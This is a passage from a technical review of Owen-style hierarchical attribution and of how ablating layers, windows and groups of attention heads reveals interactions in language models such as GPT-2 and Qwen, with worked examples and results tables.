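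The *Banzhaf–Owen value* uses the same marginal effects as the Owen value but weights them all equally, instead of by how often they occur in random orders. In this example, both values give shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. But if the three interacting components were all in one group, the Banzhaf–Owen value would give each 0.3, leaving 0.3 of the 1.2 unassigned. Because Banzhaf–Owen shares need not sum to the total effect, they are less suitable for dividing it.

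### The cost of exact values

With k groups of s members each, the Owen formula for one member contains 2^(k−1) × 2^(s−1) marginal effects. If each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small is a group of 12 heads, that is 2^22, or about 4.2 million, per head. The Shapley formula contains 2^143, or about 10^43. Many marginal effects share the same runs, so exact Owen values for all 144 heads would take about 101 million different ablations per prompt. This is far fewer than exact Shapley values would take, but still too many to repeat over a thousand prompts.

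The two-step Shapley value takes much less computation because it never combines part of one layer with other layers. It requires ablating every set of whole layers and every set of heads within each layer, a total of 53,224 ablations per prompt. But this shortcut credits heads for interactions they aren't involved in.

Deeper hierarchies also require less computation. At each level, a component's formula involves only the siblings of the group that contains it. Besner shows that if every group splits into at least two subgroups but no more than a fixed number, the computation needed for exact Winter values grows polynomially with the number of components instead of exponentially.

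### Binary trees in the SHAP library

SHAP, a popular software library for explaining predictions, uses this saving in its PartitionExplainer method, which Fulop documents. The method arranges features in a binary tree, by default according to their correlations, and starts at the top with two halves, L and R. It runs the model with neither half present, with only L, with only R, and with both. The credit for L is the average of its effects with and without R.

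The method then splits L into its two halves and repeats the procedure twice, once with R absent and once with R present, giving each result half the weight. It does the same for R and continues down the tree. If it reaches its limit on model runs, it stops and divides the remaining credit equally among the features below that point.

The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced. For 144 heads in a tree as balanced as possible, the procedure would take 15,020 runs per prompt, about 1.5 times as many as measuring every pairwise interaction.

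Fulop points out that a tree with several levels gives Winter values, not the Owen values that SHAP's documentation lists as the method's output. The distinction affects the results. Suppose three layers interact and a researcher has no reason to group any two of them. Treating the layers equally would give each a third of the interaction. A binary tree has to pair two of them, which gives those two a quarter each and the third layer half. A tree built for convenience can thus give some components a larger share only because of their position in it.

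Fulop wrote an alternative that accepts any number of branches at each level, so a researcher can build the tree from knowledge of the model. His method uses a lot of memory when the tree is deep, and he found the binary method more efficient for such trees.

### Estimating the values by sampling

If an exact calculation is too expensive, a researcher can draw permitted orders at random and average the marginal effects. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents a sampler for Owen values and related rules. Each draw selects a set of other groups, a subset of the member's own group and one example from a background dataset, which supplies values for the missing features. The sampler then computes one marginal effect. Using one example per draw avoids running the model on the whole dataset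 for every set of features. If there are as many sampled sets as examples, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of samples rather than its square.

For independent samples, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the marginal effects divided by the square root of the number of samples. If a head's marginal effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, getting the standard error down to 0.01 takes 2,500 samples. One random order takes 145 runs and gives one marginal effect for each of the 144 heads, so estimating them all this precisely would take about 362,500 runs if every head varies as much. Halving the error would take four times as many runs.

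Jullum and colleagues write that the number of sampled subsets must grow exponentially with the number of features to maintain acceptable accuracy. This does not apply to an average over random orders, whose error depends on how much the marginal effects vary, not on the number of subsets. But each component's share often becomes smaller as components are added, and smaller shares take more samples to distinguish from zero.

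Sampling also removes most of the Owen value's computational advantage over the Shapley value. Both can be estimated from random orders, and an order that keeps groups together takes as many runs as one that doesn't. A researcher who plans to sample should choose between them based on how credit ought to be divided, not on the size of the exact calculation.

### Interactions between groups

Like Shapley values, Owen values distribute credit but do not report interactions, so a researcher must measure those separately.

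The simplest measure between groups A and B is their interaction in the quotient game, with every other group intact. This misses redundancy that appears only after other groups are gone. The *Shapley interaction index* averages the interaction over different states of the rest of the model. It treats A and B as a single item in a random order of the groups, ablates everything that comes before them, and measures how far their joint damage then differs from the sum of their separate damages. In terms of the quotient game's terms M(R),

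index(A,B) = sum of M(R) / (|R| − 1) over every set of groups R that contains A and B

Suppose any one of three groups can do a job worth 1 on its own. Each pair has an interaction of 0 if the third group is intact and +1 if it is ablated. The index averages these to +1/2, so it detects the redundancy. Restoring groups instead of ablating them reverses the sign of the index but keeps its size, whereas the size of the simple pairwise interaction can change.

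With 12 layers, the runs used to compute the layers' exact Shapley values are also enough to compute the interaction index for every pair of layers. Interactions of opposite sign between components in two different layers can still cancel out before the index is computed.

### Where researchers have used Owen values

No published study appears to have computed Owen values over attention heads or layers. Most applications in machine learning treat a model's input features as the players. In 2026, researchers also used Owen values in training language models, to decide which parts of a response contributed to its reward.

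In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026), Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues trained language models to write text for product search and recommendation. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit. Their method instead divides each response into phrases, submits partial responses to the search system and measures how each phrase changes the quality of the results. In one example, adding "coats" to two other phrases raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.72. Tokens in phrases with larger effects then receive more credit. On a fashion search task, the method reached 85% on a standard measure of ranking quality after about 400 training steps, while GRPO took more than 800.

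Nath and colleagues use "Owen value" to mean a plain average of a phrase's marginal effects over runs of adjacent phrases, up to a maximum length, rather than Owen's formula. Suppose a response has three phrases and earns a reward only if all three are present. The middle phrase gets no credit, because the other two are not adjacent without it, so the average never includes the effect of adding it to them. Owen's formula would give each phrase a third of the reward if all three were in one group. The shares also may not sum to the total reward, although Nath and colleagues rescale them before training. Their results support dividing credit among phrases but are not evidence about Owen's formula.

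Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes a related method called Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards, which applies Shapley values to the tokens or phrases of a response when training on human preferences. Zhang warns that a reward model trained to score complete responses can score partial ones inaccurately because they differ from its training data. Ablating components carries a similar risk. Orders that keep groups together avoid some unusual combinations, but having one group fully present and another fully absent may be just as unusual for the model.

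## Hierarchical attribution tested on input features

Groupings of a network's inputs are easier to check than groupings of its internal components, because no reference grouping exists for the components. Some image datasets include outlines that people have drawn around the objects, which researchers can use as an approximate reference. They can group the pixels in different ways, compute attributions for each grouping, and check which scores follow the outlines best.

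A common measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both the highlighted region and the outlined object, divided by the number in either. But an accurate explanation will score badly if the classifier recognises a bus from the road beneath it. Researchers therefore also use measures that depend only on the model, such as how quickly its output recovers when they restore a masked image's pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

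Nested grouping of inputs predates these tests. Philippe Salembier and Luis Garrido proposed binary partition trees for image processing in 2000. LIME, an explanation method from 2016, divides an image into segments once and can't refine them later. In 2018, Chandan Singh, James Murdoch and Bin Yu introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition, which repeatedly merges small pieces of a text or image into larger groups and scores each group. The way it computes scores depends on the network's architecture, whereas the newer methods below only need to run the model on masked inputs.

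### The same algorithm with two trees

For images, SHAP's PartitionExplainer uses a grid that repeatedly halves each rectangle along its longer side. In 2026, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, in *ShapBPT*, kept the method of dividing credit but replaced the grid with a tree built from the image. Each pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance, defined as

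distance = squared colour range × area × √perimeter

All three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The colour range is the gap between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel, squared and summed over the channels. This term favours uniform regions, while the area term keeps the tree from becoming lopsided. The tree depends only on the image, so it is the same for every classifier.

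Attribution then works down the tree as in SHAP. It splits the region with the most credit first and, when the budget runs out, divides credit equally within each unsplit region. Each split takes two model runs, and expanding every branch to depth d takes on the order of 4^d runs, so a useful tree must isolate the object in few splits.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two trees at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, using 574 images from ImageNet-S50, a dataset with object outlines, and a standard image classifier, ResNet50. Other tests covered two vision transformers, an object detector, a facial-attribute model and a system that finds defects in photographs of hazelnuts. They plot the accuracy scores instead of listing them, but report that the image-based tree generally did better than the grid. One exception was the recovery measure for ResNet50, where the grid did slightly better.

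Their most informative test uses an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are present. This model has no interactions, so exact Owen and Shapley values are the same for every tree. Any difference between the two trees must come from regions that were still unsplit when the budget ran out. The image-based tree was more accurate at every budget they compared, and the grid needed a much larger budget to reach similar accuracy. At least part of the advantage therefore comes from faster localisation rather than a better division of interactions. The tests on real models don't separate these two effects.

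*ShapBPT* (2026) tests the distance formula in an appendix, on 100 images with a budget of 100 runs. Dropping the colour term reduced the best IoU by 24.4%, compared with 3.8% for the perimeter term. Most of the benefit therefore comes from following colour boundaries, which have no obvious counterpart inside a network.

In a user study, 20 graduate students each ranked four explanations for four images. They put the image-based tree first in 51% of the 80 rankings and the grid first in 6%. At the 5% level, the tree's lead over the grid was significant (p = 0.00008), but its leads over LIME and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, were not. The students said they liked the tree's crisp, uncluttered maps, but their preference is not evidence that the maps describe the model correctly.

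### A consistency condition for hierarchies

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use the model's output to build the tree. They want a hierarchy to have the *positive T-property*, which means that if the model assigns a segment to a category, it also assigns every larger segment containing it to that category. For example, a model that recognises a dog from a segment showing only its face should also recognise the dog from any larger segment that includes the face.

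A grid can violate this condition because it ignores object boundaries. The parent rectangle may add so much background to the face that the model no longer labels it a dog. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. These patches can split one object or join unrelated ones. The formal argument covers only grids, and it shows that violations are possible without establishing how often they occur.

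Whether a hierarchy has the T-property depends on the model as well as the segmentation. If adding pixels never lowered the model's score, every nested hierarchy would have the property, including one built from a grid. A hierarchy can violate it only if a larger segment adds pixels that counteract the evidence in the smaller segment.

O-Shap first uses an edge detector to divide the image into small segments. It then scores each segment by running the model with everything else masked, and merges neighbours with similar scores. Repeating this usually produces four or five levels. To prove that the resulting tree has the T-property, Zhou and colleagues assume that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the merged score also includes the interactions between the parts. A strong enough opposing interaction could make the model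 reject the merged segment even though it accepts each part.

Their case against ordinary Shapley values also has a gap. The null player axiom, which they call the dummy axiom, applies only to a pixel that has no effect in any combination. They argue that it wrongly gives zero to pixels that matter only as a group, but if a group matters, adding its pixels one at a time must change the output at some point, so at least one of them is not a null player. For example, if either of two pixels is enough to produce the full output, each gets half the credit.

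On ImageNet-S50 with a ResNet50 classifier, O-Shap had the best score on four of five measures. The table compares it with SHAP and with h-SHAP, a hierarchical method that uses a fixed grid:

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.2780 | 0.2248 | 0.3375 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.5659 | 0.4779 | 0.5692 |
| F1 | 0.4017 | 0.4109 | 0.4172 |
| AUC | 0.5588 | 0.5734 | 0.5867 |
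| Bounding-box agreement | 0.6149 | 0.4937 | 0.4707 |

Only the gain in IoU is large, and O-Shap does much worse than SHAP on bounding boxes. The figures also don't isolate the effect of segmentation, because the methods differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues computed Owen values with a grid, with superpixels and with their own segments, but they compare these only through example heatmaps. ShapBPT therefore gives stronger evidence that the choice of tree matters.

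O-Shap's run-time results are mixed. It took 2.36 seconds per image with the small ResNet18 and 2.55 with the much larger ResNet101, while SHAP's time rose from 2.00 to 4.11 seconds. h-SHAP never took more than half a second. When the image width rose from 32 to 256 pixels, O-Shap's time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, and SHAP's rose from 1.64 to 4.19. Zhou and colleagues call SHAP's growth exponential in the number of pixels, but its time rose only about 2.6-fold while the number of pixels rose 64-fold, so the version they timed must have been an approximation.

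They also tested a table of census records with 14 columns. The correlations between O-Shap's scores resembled those between the columns more closely than SHAP's did. They count this as a success, but it is a questionable standard for explaining a model, because a model may use only one of two correlated columns.

### Correlated inputs

How credit should be divided among correlated inputs depends on how a method fills in missing inputs. *Conditional* scores fill them in based on the known inputs, while *marginal* scores draw them from the data without regard to the known inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal scores can be unstable, meaning that two models with almost identical predictions can have very different scores.

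In one of their examples, x1 and x2 are nearly identical, all inputs average zero, and the outcome is x1 + x2 + x3. The following model then predicts almost equally well for any α between 0 and 1:

(1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 + x3

When x1 and x2 are both 1, their marginal Shapley values are 1 and 1 if α is 0, but 2 and 0 if α is 1. Their conditional values are about 1 and 1 for every α. Retraining a model could therefore move all the marginal credit from one input to the other while barely changing a prediction.

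More generally, if differences are measured as root-mean-square averages over the data, two models' conditional Shapley values never differ by more than their predictions do. Marginal Shapley values have no such limit when the inputs are dependent enough. In another example, the predictions shrink towards zero while the marginal Shapley values grow without bound.

Marginal scores can be unstable and still be correct. The models in the example use x1 and x2 differently, and marginal scores reflect that. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore associate marginal scores with explaining the model and conditional scores with explaining the data. Conditional scores are hard to estimate when there are many inputs.

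Grouping dependent inputs removes much of the conflict. In the example, the marginal score of the group {x1,x2} is 2 whether α is 0 or 1. If the groups are statistically independent, the conditional and marginal quotient games are identical, so the marginal scores, which take less computation, become as stable as the conditional ones. This holds approximately if the groups are weakly dependent. To find such groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster inputs using the maximal information coefficient, which also detects nonlinear dependence.

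This result favours treating groups as players over summing ordinary Shapley values. Conditional and marginal sums of ordinary Shapley values are guaranteed to agree only if the model is also a sum of separate functions of the groups. Sums of Owen values don't need this extra condition because they equal the group's score in the quotient game. Individual members' scores can still be unstable. With α at 1, the marginal Owen values of x1 and x2 are still 2 and 0.

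### Interactions that involve only part of a group

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) study when a group's score differs from the sum of its members' Shapley values. They call this difference a *conflict of attributions* and trace it to interactions that involve some but not all of the group's members.

They describe a model's output as a sum of AND and OR interactions. An AND interaction contributes only when all its inputs are present, as when the words "raining cats and dogs" together mean heavy rain. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its inputs is present, as when either "boring" or "disappointing" marks a film review as negative. Under ablation, a positive AND interaction behaves like serial dependence and a positive OR interaction like backup redundancy. The Shapley value divides each interaction of either kind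 equally among its inputs.

The score for a group S counts only interactions that contain all of S. If such an interaction involves the set T, a fraction |S|/|T| of it is added to the score. Everything else that S's members contribute, including their separate effects, makes up the conflict.

This explanation applies to the new score, not to the Shapley value of a merged player. The table shows how three rules score the group {a1,a2} for a single AND or OR effect of 1.2, with b1 as a separate player:

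| Inputs involved | Sum of Shapley values | Merged player | Score of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| a1, a2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| a1, b1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a1, a2, b1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For the merged player, the only conflict comes from the interaction that contains the whole group. The new score has conflicts in the rows for a1 alone and for a1 with b1. It measures how much the model uses the group as a unit rather than how much the group contributes, so two important inputs that work independently score zero.

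Zheng and colleagues turn this idea into a test of a proposed group. In the notation used for components, with |m(T)| as the absolute size of an interaction, it is

Q(S) = [sum of |m(T)| × |S|/|T| over every T that contains S] / [sum of |m(T)| × |T ∩ S|/|T| over every T that touches S]

where |T ∩ S| is the number of members that T and S share. Q is 1 if the model uses S only as a whole and 0 if it never does. Because the formula uses absolute sizes, interactions of opposite sign can't cancel. Two related ratios test how strongly each individual member belongs to the group, although one of them allows such cancellation.

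For the four invented components, Q is 0.77 for {a1,a2} and 0 for {b1,b2}. Q for {a1,a2} would be 1 without the +0.6 and −0.6 interactions between the two groups, which cancel each other. The alternative groups {a1,b1} and {a2,b2} both score 0.23. Q therefore supports merging a1 and a2 but not b1 and b2.

Zheng and colleagues trained small networks on 20 functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.948 for groups that the functions always used whole, 0.590 for groups they sometimes used whole, and 0.013 for groups they never used whole. For the language model BERT-large on film reviews, Q was 0.743 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which contains only part of the title "Blair Witch". These two chosen phrases illustrate the test but don't show how reliable it is on real text.

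Q also depends on how the output is divided into AND and OR interactions. Suppose two backups each add 1 to the output alone and still add only 1 together. These outputs fit a single OR interaction of 1, which gives Q = 1. They also fit two separate effects of 1 and an AND interaction of −1, which gives Q = 1/3. Zheng and colleagues choose the division with the smallest total interaction strength, here the single OR.

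The amount of computation is a greater obstacle, because the test needs the model's output for every subset of inputs. The experiments therefore used only ten words per review and ten stones in an application to the board game Go. Q can be used to check a grouping of a few components, but not to choose groups among 144 heads.

### From inputs to components

The formulas also apply to internal components because they require only an output for each set of intact parts. A limited budget has the same effect here as on input features, so a search that stops before splitting a layer will divide the layer's credit evenly among its heads, even if their contributions are very unequal.

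The stability results suggest a similar problem for components. Replacing an activation with its value from an unrelated input resembles marginal filling, since it ignores the other components' activations. If two heads have nearly identical outputs, two equally good models could divide the same computation between them differently, and only the pair's total would be stable. This is a prediction from the theory, not a finding about heads. Independent groups are also harder to find inside a network, because components in different layers read from the same residual stream.

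The outside standard does not carry over to model components, because no one can draw an outline around the attention heads that belong together. The head classes of the IOI circuit are the nearest substitute, but researchers identified them partly by ablation, so they are not independent evidence about ablation scores. Measures such as the recovery curve still work, but they test a ranking only against the model's own behaviour. Components also lack the spatial neighbourhoods that both image methods use to limit which parts can merge.

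Components also respond to one another. Masking one pixel leaves the other pixels unchanged, but ablating an early head changes what every later layer receives, so an intact later head may behave differently in each run. The damage d(S) is still well defined, but the interactions within it include these responses. Holding later activations fixed would remove the responses, including the compensation that makes backup heads important.

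For the same reason, groups based on a run without ablations can misplace dormant backup heads. Grouping heads by correlations between their normal activations may not put a backup with the head it stands in for. O-Shap merges parts with similar individual scores. If those scores were the damage from ablating each head alone, this rule would group the backup with irrelevant heads.

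## Experiments on whole layers and windows of layers

Layers are ready-made groups that stay the same for every prompt, and there are few enough to test every pair. Even GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers, has only 1,128 pairs.

### Heads that share a layer

Heads in the same layer cannot feed each other, so they interact only through later nonlinear steps. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it. The same reasoning works for two heads in one layer. If δA and δB are the changes that ablation makes to the two heads' outputs, then

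I(A,B) = −δA · H · δB

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the stream, averaged over the states between the four runs (neither head ablated, A, B, and both). H measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. If both heads push the output in the same direction with diminishing returns, the interaction is positive, because each head matters more once the other is gone.

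On IOI prompts, head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, had interactions of +0.040 and −0.014 logits with two backup name movers in the same layer. The strongest interaction Vaidvanathan and colleagues list between any two heads is +0.630, for a head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. Two pairs are too few to show that heads in the same layer generally interact weakly.

"Whole layer" can mean the attention heads alone or the heads plus the MLP. In GPT-2, the MLP receives the heads' output, so the larger unit contains a serial path from the heads to the MLP. In GPT-J and Pythia, two other families of language model, the heads and the MLP work in parallel from the same input, so the larger unit has no such path. The same layer ablation can therefore merge different kinds of interaction in different models.

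### Opposite effects in layer 10

Components that share a layer may have opposite effects on the answer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated each head of the IOI circuit separately, using replacement activations from prompts without a repeated name. Six of the circuit's 26 heads are in layer 10 of GPT-2 small:

| Head in layer 10 | Class | Damage in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name mover | +0.378 |
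| 6 | Backup name mover | +0.177 |
| 10 | Backup name mover | +0.113 |
| 1 | Backup name mover | +0.110 |
| 2 | Backup name mover | +0.052 |
| 7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 |

The six effects sum to −0.419, although their absolute values sum to 2.079. Judged by the sum, these heads slightly hinder the task and together matter less than the layer 5 head with the largest effect (1.082). Effects also cancel in layer 9, where those of the four circuit heads sum to only +0.133 and their absolute values sum to 1.127, even though two of these heads recover the most when restored alone. In layers 5, 7 and 8, every circuit head has a positive effect, so nothing cancels.

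The −0.419 is the sum of the six heads' separate effects, not a measured ablation of the layer. Ablating all of layer 10 would also include interactions among these heads and all effects involving the layer's other six. Those terms could be large. For example, removing head 7 causes an improvement of 1.25 when the three name movers are intact, but damage of 0.27 when all three are ablated. One of the three is in layer 10. The sum also depends on the direction of patching. Restoring the six heads one at a time in a corrupted run gives a sum of +0.380.

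Ablating the layer directly takes one extra run per prompt. Subtracting the 12 heads' separate effects from the layer's effect gives the total interaction among the heads.

### Interactions between layers

Once a group spans several layers, some of its members can feed others. The early MLPs of GPT-2 small show how this mixes with redundancy. On the task of completing a year, two of whose interactions appeared earlier, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all six pairs among the first four MLPs, using mean ablation:

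| MLPs of layers | Interaction in logits |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had earlier described these MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that layer 2 does not rely on layer 1. In a simple chain, every interaction would be negative. Four of the interactions are negative, but the layer 2 MLP partly substitutes for both of its neighbours.

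Moving a window of three ablated MLPs by one layer can change the sign of their total pairwise interaction. The total is −0.461 for layers 0 to 2 and +0.311 for layers 1 to 3. Unless the third-order terms reverse this, ablating the first group together does less damage than the sum of the damages from ablating each MLP alone, and ablating the second group together does more.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured interactions across layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. A greedy search over all 336 heads and 28 MLPs looked for up to six components that recovered the right name in each of five IOI examples. In three examples it found both a head and an MLP. Khemais zeroed the first of each, separately and together, and divided the size of the interaction by the sum of the sizes of the two separate effects:

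| Names in the example | Relative size of the interaction |
|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.066 |

In the first two examples, the MLP was in layer 22 or 23 and the head was in layer 25. In the third, the head was in layer 19 and the MLP was in layer 22. These are interactions between single components several layers apart, not between whole layers. Khemais calls the results mixed. There was only one example per pair, and the choice of components was arbitrary, so the results show that such interactions occur in a model of this size, but not how often.

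The separate effects didn't predict the sign of the interaction either. In the Sarah and Tom example, both ablations did damage, yet the interaction was negative, at −0.117 logits. Khemais gives a structural reason to expect no simple rule. The interaction depends on how much of the earlier component's missing output would have reached the later one and on how sensitive the later one is to it, and the two separate scores measure neither.

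A second experiment covered five small transformers with four layers each, trained on a lookup task. Khemais ran 18 ablations that each touched at least two layers, on 80 pairs of inputs per ablation, and compared the true result with a simple prediction in which the ablated contributions vanish and no other component responds. The prediction's error has two parts:

- The first comes from the network's response to ablating each layer by itself. Its median size was 0.31 logits.
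- The second appears only when the ablation covers several layers. It equals minus the sum of the interactions between them, and its median size was 0.59 logits.

The median size of the total error was 0.30 logits, because the two parts often partly cancelled each other. In one ablation of two heads in different layers, the first part had a median size of 3.85 logits, while the total error had a median size of 0.11. A prediction that ignores interactions can therefore be nearly right even when the network's layers interact strongly.

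Theory can't yet replace these measurements. Khemais derived an upper limit on how much a head's output can change when its input from one earlier token changes. The limit held at all 12 places tested in the Qwen model, but it was 12 to 111 times larger than the estimated response. Bounding an interaction between distant layers would require multiplying such limits across every layer in between, which could make the result too loose to use.

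### Restoring windows of layers

A *window* is a run of adjacent layers that researchers patch at the same time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used windows to find where GPT models recall facts. They corrupted the subject of a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), then restored the clean outputs of several adjacent MLPs at once. Recovery of the correct answer peaked in the early-middle layers at the subject's last token, and they proposed that models retrieve facts there.

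A peak in such a plot reflects the effect of restoring the whole window, not just the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much joint patching contributes. They restored the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, added up the effects of adjacent layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same number of layers together. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower paired with one about the Kinkakuji Temple.

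They varied three things:

- the width of the window, which was 3, 5 or 10 layers;
- the corruption, which was either random noise or replacing the subject with the other subject in the pair;
- the output measure, which was either the probability of the correct answer or the logit difference.

Across these combinations, the highest joint effect in the middle layers was typically at least 1.2 times the highest summed effect. With noise and probability, the combination Meng and colleagues used, the ratio was 1.40 for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 for windows of 5 and 1.59 for windows of 10. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15.

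Zhang and Nanda offer two competing explanations for the surplus, both speculative. One is that several layers together do something that none can do alone, such as giving the correct token a large boost, and only a window reveals it. The other is that the window exaggerates weak localisation. When a researcher restores a single MLP, its neighbours still receive corrupted input and may output misleading results. Restoring the neighbours too prevents this, so the joint effect includes protection from corruption as well as the layers' own contributions. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

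Part of the surplus could also come from measuring the output as a probability. Suppose three layers each independently raise the correct token's logit by 1, and its probability starts at 1%. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 2.7%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. Restoring all three raises it to about 17%, a gain of 16 points, which is roughly three times the sum of the separate gains. This can't be the whole explanation, because the typical gap of 20% or more also applies to the logit difference, which is linear in the logits.

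The surplus is evidence against two simple arrangements, a set of backups and a strict chain. In either one, restoring a single layer can already recover the output, so the joint effect would be smaller than the sum of the individual effects. A surplus requires either that several clean contributions depend on each other or that corrupted neighbours weaken the effect of a layer restored alone. The totals don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

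The corruption method matters more than joint patching. For every window width, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacing the subject did, and with replacement the peak near layer 16 hardly stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in training, but they do not dismiss the noise results. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four.

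The choice of output measure also affects how strongly the results favour the subject's last token. With noise and windows of 5, the total effect at that token was 1.74 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. The case for a specific site of factual recall is therefore weaker than it appears in the original plots, but the evidence that the middle MLPs interact is fairly good.

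### Windows in models that read charts

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, used windows to check a finding from single layers. They studied two models that take images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 language layers) and InternVL3.5-8B (36 language layers). The models had to read the exact value of one bar in a synthetic chart. Niu and colleagues changed one element of the chart, such as the bar's height, the axis scale or the legend colours. They then restored the original states at the affected image positions while the model processed the altered chart. Each condition used 500 examples that both models answered correctly before and after the change.

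Restoring the legend stopped working at earlier layers than restoring the bar or the axis. In Qwen, the effect of restoring the bar had fallen to half its initial size by layer 16 or 17, while that of restoring the axis lasted until layer 22. In InternVL the two were close, at layers 24 and 23. If the model spread the information over neighbouring layers, patching one layer at a time could have underestimated how long the information remained available. Patching windows of two and four layers recovered more of the original answer, but the effect of restoring the legend still faded before that of the bar or the axis.

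This is evidence that the order doesn't depend on patching single layers, but it doesn't settle the dispute about factual recall. Niu and colleagues restored the whole residual stream at the chosen positions, whereas the earlier studies restored only what the MLPs added to it. Because the stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next, restoring either of two early layers may recover nearly the whole answer. Their separate effects would then add up to almost twice the effect of restoring both together, and comparing the joint effect with that sum would mostly measure the overlap.

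Another experiment by Niu and colleagues isolates an interaction between layers more directly. They swapped the legend's colours, then restored the legend in an early layer. In a deeper layer, they reset the prompt words that name the data series to the states they had when the model read the altered chart. The reset reduced recovery from 0.967 to 0.541 in Qwen and from 0.910 to 0.701 in InternVL, where 1 means full recovery. Without the early restoration, the reset would have changed nothing, because the words would already have been in those states, so the whole reduction is an interaction between the two interventions. Much of the legend's effect therefore passes through those words, along a serial path that a window of adjacent layers might not have covered.

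### What varying the window can show

Comparing several widths gives more information than any single width. Suppose that restoring a set of layers can recover a behaviour worth 1, and that at most five adjacent layers matter. Four simple arrangements give the following results:

| Arrangement | Layers with an effect alone | Peak for 1 layer | Peak for 3 layers | Peak for 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
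| One layer does everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five layers each add a fifth | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| All five must be clean together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any one of the five is enough | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wider window can have a taller peak simply because it replaces more of the computation. In the second row, it recovers exactly the sum of the separate effects, so a taller peak alone is not evidence of interaction. The first and last rows have identical peaks, and telling them apart requires checking how many layers have an effect on their own. This is harder to see with wider windows, because a single important layer raises every window that contains it. With windows of five layers, it produces a plateau five positions wide.

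Ablating windows of different widths can also measure an interaction between two particular layers. For layers i and j, with i before j, take

d(i to j) − d(i to j−1) − d(i+1 to j) + d(i+1 to j−1)

where each d is the damage from ablating every layer in the stated range, and an empty range has damage 0. Every term that lacks either end layer cancels. The result is the interaction between layers i and j when all the layers between them are already ablated.

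Measuring every window of layers takes as many runs as measuring every pair and single layer, because each pair marks the ends of exactly one window. For GPT-2 XL, that is 1,176 runs plus one intact run. The two sets of runs detect different interactions. If three adjacent layers are backups for one another, every pairwise interaction is 0, but the window formula gives +1 for the first and third. If layers 1 and 5 are backups for each other but both rely on layer 3, ablating the pair gives +1, while the window formula gives 0 because ablating layer 3 has already broken the behaviour. Neither set of runs can detect opposing heads inside a layer, since every run ablates all of that layer's heads or none.

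## Experiments on groups of attention heads with known roles

Grouping heads by role separates heads that work against each other in the same layer, which ablating whole layers can't do. The main test case is the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues defined its classes of heads in 2022, partly by ablating groups. For example, they found the backup name movers by removing all three name movers. Three studies from June and July 2026 measured interactions within and between these classes.

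Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting both from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10.

### Name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the backups, and both classes together in GPT-2 small, setting the output of each head to zero. They measured the fall in the margin between the correct name's logit and the repeated name's, which was 2.57 in the intact model:

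| Ablated heads | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Total interaction within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Subtracting the two classes' joint damages from 1.30 leaves an interaction of +0.72 between the classes. All the net redundancy is therefore between the classes, and the damage from ablating heads within one class is close to additive while the other class is intact. Random sets of the same size were also roughly additive. Three joint ablations are enough to find redundancy that is not visible from eleven single ablations, if the researcher already knows which heads go in which class.

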